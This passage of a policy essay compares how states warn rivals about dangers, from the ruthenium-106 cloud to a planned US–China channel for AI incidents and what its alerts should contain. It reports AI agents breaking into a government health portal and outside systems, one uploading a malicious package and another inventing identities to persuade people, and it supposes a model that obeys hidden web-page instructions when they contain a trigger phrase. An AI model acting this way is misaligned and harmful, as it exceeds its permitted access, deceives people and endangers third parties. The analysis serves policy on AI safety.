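Measurements had found ruthenium without the other substances that a damaged reactor releases. *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, by the French nuclear regulator ASN, concluded that the ruthenium must have come from reprocessing spent fuel or making radioactive sources. It added that no country had told the IAEA that it was the origin, although the 1986 convention requires the country responsible to do so. French scientists traced the cloud to an area between the Volga and the Urals. IRSN's *Ruthenium 106 in Europe*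 (2017) estimated that a release of that size in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres.

The Mayak nuclear complex lies in that area. In November Russia's weather service reported that a station near Mayak had measured ruthenium at 986 times the usual level. The next day Rosatom, the state company that owns Mayak, denied any incident at its facilities, according to *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017). In December a commission that included Rosatom representatives denied that Mayak was the source, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies It Is the Source of Radioactive Cloud Over Europe* (2017). Days later, a senior official at the plant made a concession that Bellona (2017), an environmental group, described as a small step towards admitting that the ruthenium could have come from there.

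Rosatom's *FSUE Mayak Production Association is not the source of the exceeded content* argued that an accident with spent fuel would have released dozens of other substances, and that Mayak had not made any ruthenium sources in 2017. An international commission then took up the question. IRSN (2018) still thought an incident at Mayak was a possible explanation, while Russia's regulator reported that its inspections had found no incident. In July 2018 the European regulators' group ENSREG regretted that there was no joint conclusion, and it was still waiting for a Russian institute to answer questions from four European members of the commission. A 2019 study, described in Science News' *How a 2017 radioactive plume may be tied to Russia*, set out evidence that the cloud came from Mayak and suggested that workers there had tried and failed to make radioactive material for a physics experiment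 in Italy.

If the study is right, Russia concealed an accident that the convention seems to cover. But a state could argue that it had no duty to report. Article 1 applies only to a release that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention does not define significance, and the levels measured across Europe posed little danger. For less serious accidents, Article 3 says only that states "may" notify. So the convention lists precisely what a notification must contain, but uses a loose word to define when one is required. Russia never had to use this argument because it denied that there had been an accident.

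The cloud also shows that governments can learn about a danger without being warned. As in 1986, European governments could use measurements to work out most of what they needed to know to protect their own people, which in this case was that they did not need to act. The people who would have gained most from a warning lived near the source, and foreign monitoring stations could do little for them.

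In June 2020 Sweden and Finland detected tiny amounts of several radioactive substances in the air. The IAEA asked its members about them. According to its *Ruthenium and Cesium detections in Europe* (2020), every state that replied said it had found no event on its territory that could explain them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the source was too small for its own government to notice, a government hid it, or it was in a country that did not reply.

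### How far the cases can be trusted

The cases differ in many ways besides the amount of detail.

| Case | Most specific message reported | When it came | Evidence for its contents | Receiver's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Damaged reactor, "some" leakage | Two to three days after the explosion | Official texts and minutes | Own measurements, then precautions |
| St Petersburg, 2017 | Enough to help find suspects | Before the planned attack | Both governments' announcements | Arrests |
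| Crocus City Hall, 2024 | Venue and group | About two weeks before | Unnamed American officials; Russia disputes it | No extra security at the venue |
| Kerman, 2024 | Location | About a week before | Unnamed American officials; Iran denies it | Unclear |
| Ruthenium-106, 2017 | None | Never | Other states' measurements | Own measurements |

The American cases, in which two of three warnings did not prevent an attack, may overstate how often specific warnings fail, because governments tend to hide the successes. If a warning works, the sender wants to protect its source and the receiver may not want to admit that a rival helped it. The St Petersburg case is public only because Putin chose to thank Trump openly. If a warning fails, the sender has a reason to tell reporters that it tried. Suppose that rivals exchange 100 warnings, of which 80 help to prevent an attack and 20 don't. If the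 public hears about 5% of the successes and half of the failures, it will know of 4 successes and 10 failures, and will think that 71% of warnings fail when the true share is 20%.

Bare alerts are probably even harder to find. Newspapers are unlikely to report that one government told another of "anomalous activity" and nothing followed. The public record therefore can't show how often vague warnings lead to useful precautions, or how often receivers ignore them.

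It is also hard to separate the effect of detail from the effect of trust. Russia acted on an American warning in 2017 and seems to have neglected one in 2024. Relations had collapsed by then, but the warnings probably also differed in how much Russia could check. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered. The 2024 warning, which concerned Crocus City Hall, does show that naming the target is not always enough.

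Chernobyl is the best-documented case, but it is a poor guide to how states warn rivals about dangers they have discovered, because the Soviet Union had caused the danger itself and had to decide whether to admit a failure. The 2024 US warnings to Russia and Iran are closer to the case of a state that finds a threat on a rival's territory, since the United States was reporting someone else's plot. However, the plots mostly endangered Russia and Iran, so the United States lost much less than they did when the warnings failed.

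## Warnings about AI incidents

The United States had no agreed format for its warnings to Russia and Iran. It could have one with China, because the two governments plan a standing channel for AI incidents and could agree in advance on what an alert must contain. By early December 2026, they appeared to have agreed on very little, at least in public.

### What the two governments have announced

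On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, the Associated Press reported. Chinese officials neither accepted nor described the idea in public, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 25 September the White House announced a channel in a fact sheet, and China's government published its own list of results the next day. The two texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word.

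| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Next round of talks | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Contents of an alert | None | None |
| Deadline for sending one | None | None |

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Most people use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, so a duty officer who took the American text literally could conclude that a fault in an ordinary chatbot doesn't belong in the channel. The negotiators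 presumably know that the two terms mean the same thing here, but the officer on duty in an emergency may not have taken part in the negotiations.

The word "incident" is just as open to interpretation. Bessent's proposal covered events that could affect national security, and by 10 November he was speaking of "serious incidents". Before the summit, officials had also discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Such a warning may concern something that has not happened yet, which many people would not call an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

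Neither state has a clear duty to send anything through the channel. Stanciuc reported that Bessent presented it as a means of communication, not a treaty. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, by contrast, binds the states that joined it.

The channel was probably not in use by early December. In his November remarks Bessent gave no start date and did not explain how the two sides would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). On 18 November, the eve of the leaders' next meeting, an analyst quoted by Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, still considered an AI security hotline possible. After that meeting Bessent announced a different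 agreement, that humans should be involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A week later neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. However, the two governments could have opened the channel quietly, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear of an alert that went well.

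American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not survive the change of American administration, mainly because of who staffed it (Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*). Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years then passed without official AI talks. Officials would therefore have to interpret the first alert from the other side without knowing how that side uses its words.

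### Where interests meet and part

In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee, a specialist on China's economy, said Chinese officials feared that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese networks exposed. In Lee's view, this gave China a real incentive to support crisis communication. But China also sees AI agents as a chance to overtake its rivals, so it would have reason to doubt an American warning that called for shutting agents down.

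Washington's position is also mixed. In his 10 November speech, Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but also that "our interests will not always coincide" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He may have meant the misunderstanding that Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warned about, in which a state mistakes an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. A bare alert can help a little, because a state planning an attack would be unlikely to announce it, but a suspicious receiver could read the alert as an alibi.

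EconoTimes reported that the channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models. If so, the sender would usually be reporting a failure at home, as the Soviet Union was after Chernobyl, and embarrassment would matter more than it did in the American warnings about terrorists. The agreement may also not cover A's situation in the invented case if the agents A found came from B or from a source A could not identify.

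### How two companies' incidents came to light

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government did not learn of this until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

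The breach came in June and the news in September, so the delay was at least 63 days. Rivalry cannot explain it, since Australia is an American ally. Even a bare alert in June would have let Australian officials save the portal's access records and check their other portals. By September, a detailed report was mostly useful for working out what had happened.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. If the company knew about these cases in June, a deadline for issuing warnings would have helped. If it found some of them later by going back through old records, it could not have warned anyone sooner, and better monitoring would have helped more than a stricter rule about alerts.

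Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. British government testers reported a separate case, in which a model made up identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

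These disclosures covered several things a foreign government would want to know, including which model was involved, how it got out of the test and what it did. They were also the company's account of its own failure. The malicious package is the easiest detail for an outsider to use, because anyone who knew its name could check whether they had installed it. The package was already public, so naming it would reveal little about how Anthropic had found it.

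Both companies' incidents show a weakness in the plan for a channel between governments. Washington can pass on only what it knows, and an American company may learn of a danger first. American officials planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information, according to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites. Laboratories could then warn each other directly, but they would be giving competitors details of their own failures.

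### What each detail is worth and what it costs

Suppose the two governments draw up a form with eight entries: the time, the affected sector, the kind of system, technical signatures, the model's identity, the route of entry, whether the incident is contained, and the recommended action.

B can use the time of the first sighting to decide which records to save and search. Sharing it carries little risk for A, although an exact minute might expose one of A's hidden sensors by matching the moment it recorded something. A can avoid this by giving only the day.

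If A names the affected sector, such as hospitals or banks, B knows whom to call first. But organisations in other sectors may relax, as Shapiro and Cohen feared with terrorism alerts. Naming a sector inside B's territory also shows that A has been watching that sector.

A warning can describe the kind of system involved in a few words, such as "an agent acting on its own" or "a stolen model". B needs this information to choose any targeted response, and sharing it rarely exposes a source or helps an attacker. For most incidents, it is probably the detail that helps B most with the least risk to A.

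B can check technical signatures for itself, but file signatures quickly become outdated. Changing one character in a program changes its signature completely, and an agent that writes code can alter a program every time it copies it. A description of behaviour, such as the pattern in which the agents open accounts, stays useful for longer but lets B infer more about what A can observe.

Naming the model can be very useful to B if the model is on public sale, because B's engineers can buy access and test their defences against it the same day. But naming it usually means that A either embarrasses one of its own companies or accuses one of B's. B may then suspect a commercial motive, especially after September's accusations about copied models. A may also not know which model it has seen.

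The route of entry helps attackers as much as defenders, so B should expect it only after A has repaired its own systems.

How urgently B needs to act depends heavily on whether the incident is contained, which A is badly placed to judge. A company can confirm that it has switched off its own copy of an agent, but not that no other copy exists. The Soviet message that the situation had "stabilised" shows how little the word can mean. The entry would be more useful if A had to state what it has switched off, where and when.

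If state A's warning recommends what state B should do, B saves time, but B has reason to doubt advice from a rival that gains when B shuts down its servers. A could instead list the steps it has taken itself. B can sometimes check these from outside, for example by seeing that A's hospitals have gone offline, and a state is unlikely to take its own hospitals offline to mislead a rival.

### What existing rules ask for

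Governments already ask companies for some of these details. The table compares three sets of rules from 2025: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and China's rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents, which are not specific to AI.

| | California | EU code | China's cybersecurity rules |
|---|---|---|---|
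| Time | Date | Start and end dates | Time and place |
| Affected sector | Nothing | Harm and affected group | Affected organisation and system |
| Kind of system | Whether the developer was using the model internally | Model involved | Type of incident |
| Technical signatures | Nothing | Material showing the model's involvement | Clues for tracing the source |
| Model identity | Nothing | Model involved | Nothing |
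| Route of entry | Nothing | Chain of events and root cause | Attack path and software flaws |
| Whether contained | Nothing | Company's response | Steps taken and their effect |
| Advised action | Nothing | What authorities should do | Planned steps and requests for help |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As little as 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

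California also asks for a short, plain description and the reasons the incident qualifies, so a company could supply much more than the minimum. But its definition leaves out many incidents that would interest a foreign government. For example, it covers the theft of a model's weights only if the theft causes death or bodily injury. The EU code lists the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which companies must report within five days. The Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside California's definition, though it might have counted as a serious breach under the EU code if it had happened in Europe.

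A company reports to an authority that can question it and, in many cases, fine it. B has no such power over A, so a form for rivals should probably ask for less than the European one. A shorter form could follow the Chinese rules, which let an organisation that cannot yet establish the cause, effects or likely course of an incident first report the basic facts about itself, the incident and the steps it has taken, and send the rest later.

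### Three dangers behind the same three words

Suppose A sends B "anomalous activity detected" in each of three different emergencies.

Suppose country A warns country B that AI agents are spreading across cloud networks both countries use. A knows this from software it planted in B's networks, and it gives no details because it wants to protect that source. Within hours, B could still tell cloud companies to save their logs, require a person to approve each new account, and cancel the access keys that programs use to log in. This would slow many kinds of agents but cause some disruption. The most useful detail A could add is a signature of the agents, ideally a network address they contact or a pattern in the accounts they open, because B could use it to find affected machines and confirm the warning. If every signature would expose the planted software, A could instead name the repository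 where the agents are working.

Suppose thieves have copied the weights of an unreleased model that is very good at breaking into computers. Country A's government wants to warn country B because the thieves may attack both countries, but it doesn't want investors or allies to hear of the theft, and it fears that B will try to get a copy. A therefore sends only a vague alert. B would search its networks for strange activity and find none, because the thieves are running the model on their own machines. The most useful detail to add would be the kind of system, such as "a stolen model that can find and exploit software flaws", so that B would know to patch its software faster. The model's name would add little because nobody outside the company has used it, and a file signature would catch only unaltered copies.

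Researchers in country A discover that a popular open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) obeys instructions hidden in web pages if they contain a certain phrase. Banks and hospitals in both countries use the model. Its developer cannot repair or recall their copies, so every user has to act separately. A withholds the phrase because it can be used as a weapon and because A wants to protect its own hospitals first. B can do almost nothing within hours of a warning about "activity", since nothing has happened yet and the word doesn't suggest a fault in a model. The model's name and version would help B most, because it could then find the organisations that run the model and tell them to stop it from reading web pages. Anyone who intercepted a warning with those details would learn which model to study but would still have to find the phrase.

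If a company in B built that model, B might suspect A of trying to damage a competitor. A could reduce the suspicion by showing that its own hospitals had stopped using the model too.

The shared wording also makes false reassurance likely. Suppose B thinks spreading agents, stolen weights, a faulty model and a false alarm are equally likely explanations for the warning, and a search of its networks has an 80% chance of finding agents if they are there. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a false alarm rises only from 25% to 31%. But an official who took "activity" to mean agents, and thought agents and a false alarm equally likely, would put the probability of a false alarm at 83% after the same search and would probably stop looking.

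### Should the channel accept bare alerts?

If the two governments accept bare alerts, B should get warnings earlier. Suppose agents double the number of machines they occupy every six hours, and A needs a day to extract a signature. The number of machines would grow sixteenfold in that day. If a bare alert leads B to take general precautions that slow the doubling to every twelve hours, the number would grow only fourfold, and B would have a quarter as many machines to clean when the signature arrives. There would be no gain if the precautions didn't slow the agents, and much less for stolen weights or a faulty model, which don't spread that quickly.

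But early alerts are less reliable. Suppose an odd event has a one in ten chance of being dangerous in the first hour after A sees it, and a day's investigation can raise this to one in two. On the figures from the earlier decision example, B should ignore a bare alert at one in ten and act on a detailed one at one in two. If A sends many first-hour alerts, B could start to ignore the channel, as people did with the American colour code, and miss the detailed warnings sent through it.

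Requiring a minimum level of detail would make each alert more useful, but some senders would stay silent instead. In the earlier example, where A found the agents through planted software, its best message depended on how much it valued that access. The table shows what A would send with and without such a rule, assuming it stays silent if revealing the required details would do A more harm than the warning does good.

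| Value A puts on its access | No minimum | Must name the repository | Must also send the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Repository and logs | Repository and logs | Repository and logs |
| 10 to 32 | Repository | Repository | Repository and logs |
| 32 to 80 | Repository | Repository | Nothing |
| 80 to 120 | Bare alert | Repository | Nothing |
| Above 120 | Bare alert | Nothing | Nothing |

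A rule that demands the logs makes A disclose more when its access is worth between 10 and 32, but when the access is worth between 32 and 80, the rule deprives B of the repository's name. The milder rule is better for B because it turns some bare alerts into usable ones and silences A only when the access is extremely valuable. A required minimum should therefore consist of details that nearly every sender can disclose with little loss, and the kind of system is the obvious candidate. With that detail, B would at least have known what to look for in all three emergencies.

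A sender could follow the rule and still be vague, for example by entering "networks" as the affected sector. The two governments could limit this by agreeing on a fixed set of options for each entry, with examples, in both languages, though A could still choose the wrong option.

### Staged alerts

The two governments could also ask for different details at different times. Nuclear operators already report in stages, and so do companies that follow the EU code, which must update their first report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. Agents that spread within hours would need a much faster timetable. One possible timetable is below.

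| Message | Sent within | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 2 hours of A deciding that B may be at risk | Time, kind of system, affected sector if known |
| Second message | 24 hours | One detail that B can check, and what A has switched off |
| Third message | 72 hours | Model identity, steps A has taken, route of entry if A has repaired it |
| Closing message | End of the incident | What happened, or why it was a false alarm |

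With a timetable, B can attribute a blank entry in the first notice to haste, but it has less reason to do so three days later. The timetable also helps an honest sender, because nobody expects it to know the model's name after two hours. A could mark each gap as "not known" or "known but withheld". B could not check which was true, but some of the Tilburg students gave up lying when they could be vague, which suggests that some officials would prefer an honest "withheld" to a false "not known".

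The main weakness is that A's incentive to continue may fade. Once A has sent the first notice, it can prove that it warned B, and once it has protected its own systems, it has less to gain from B's response. B cannot force A to send a second message, but it can track how often A follows up. B has good reason to prepare for the next notice if A has followed up on nine in ten, but can treat it as noise if A has followed up on only one in ten. Both sides would need a fair number of minor incidents to build such a record, which is a reason to set the threshold low and use the channel often.

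A closing message would also stop old alerts from piling up.

### Separating signatures from their source

The second message depends on A having a detail that B can check and that doesn't reveal how A got it. American intelligence agencies face the same problem with their allies and often write a "tearline" version of a report, which gives the findings without the sources. For an AI alert, A could send a list of network addresses without the logs that contain them or the times it saw them.

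Removing the logs is not always enough to hide A's software. If only one machine in B's networks could have seen an address, B can work out from the address alone where to look. A's analysts would have to check how many other places each item was visible from. An address that any cloud company could have noticed is safe to send. A could also ask a company to look for the agents in its own records and publish what it finds, so that B gets the signature from a different, genuine source. This takes longer and alerts everyone, including whoever released the agents.

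An independent body could check A's evidence and pass on only the usable part, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some intelligence. The American government seems unlikely to accept such a body for AI. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

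Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, lets two sides compare lists without a third party and learn only which entries appear on both. A would enter the addresses it had linked to the agents, and B the addresses it had found in its own traffic. B would learn which of A's addresses had contacted its machines but would not see the rest, which might reveal what else A was watching. The two governments would need to agree on the software beforehand. They would also need to limit the length of the lists, or B could enter every possible address and recover A's whole list.
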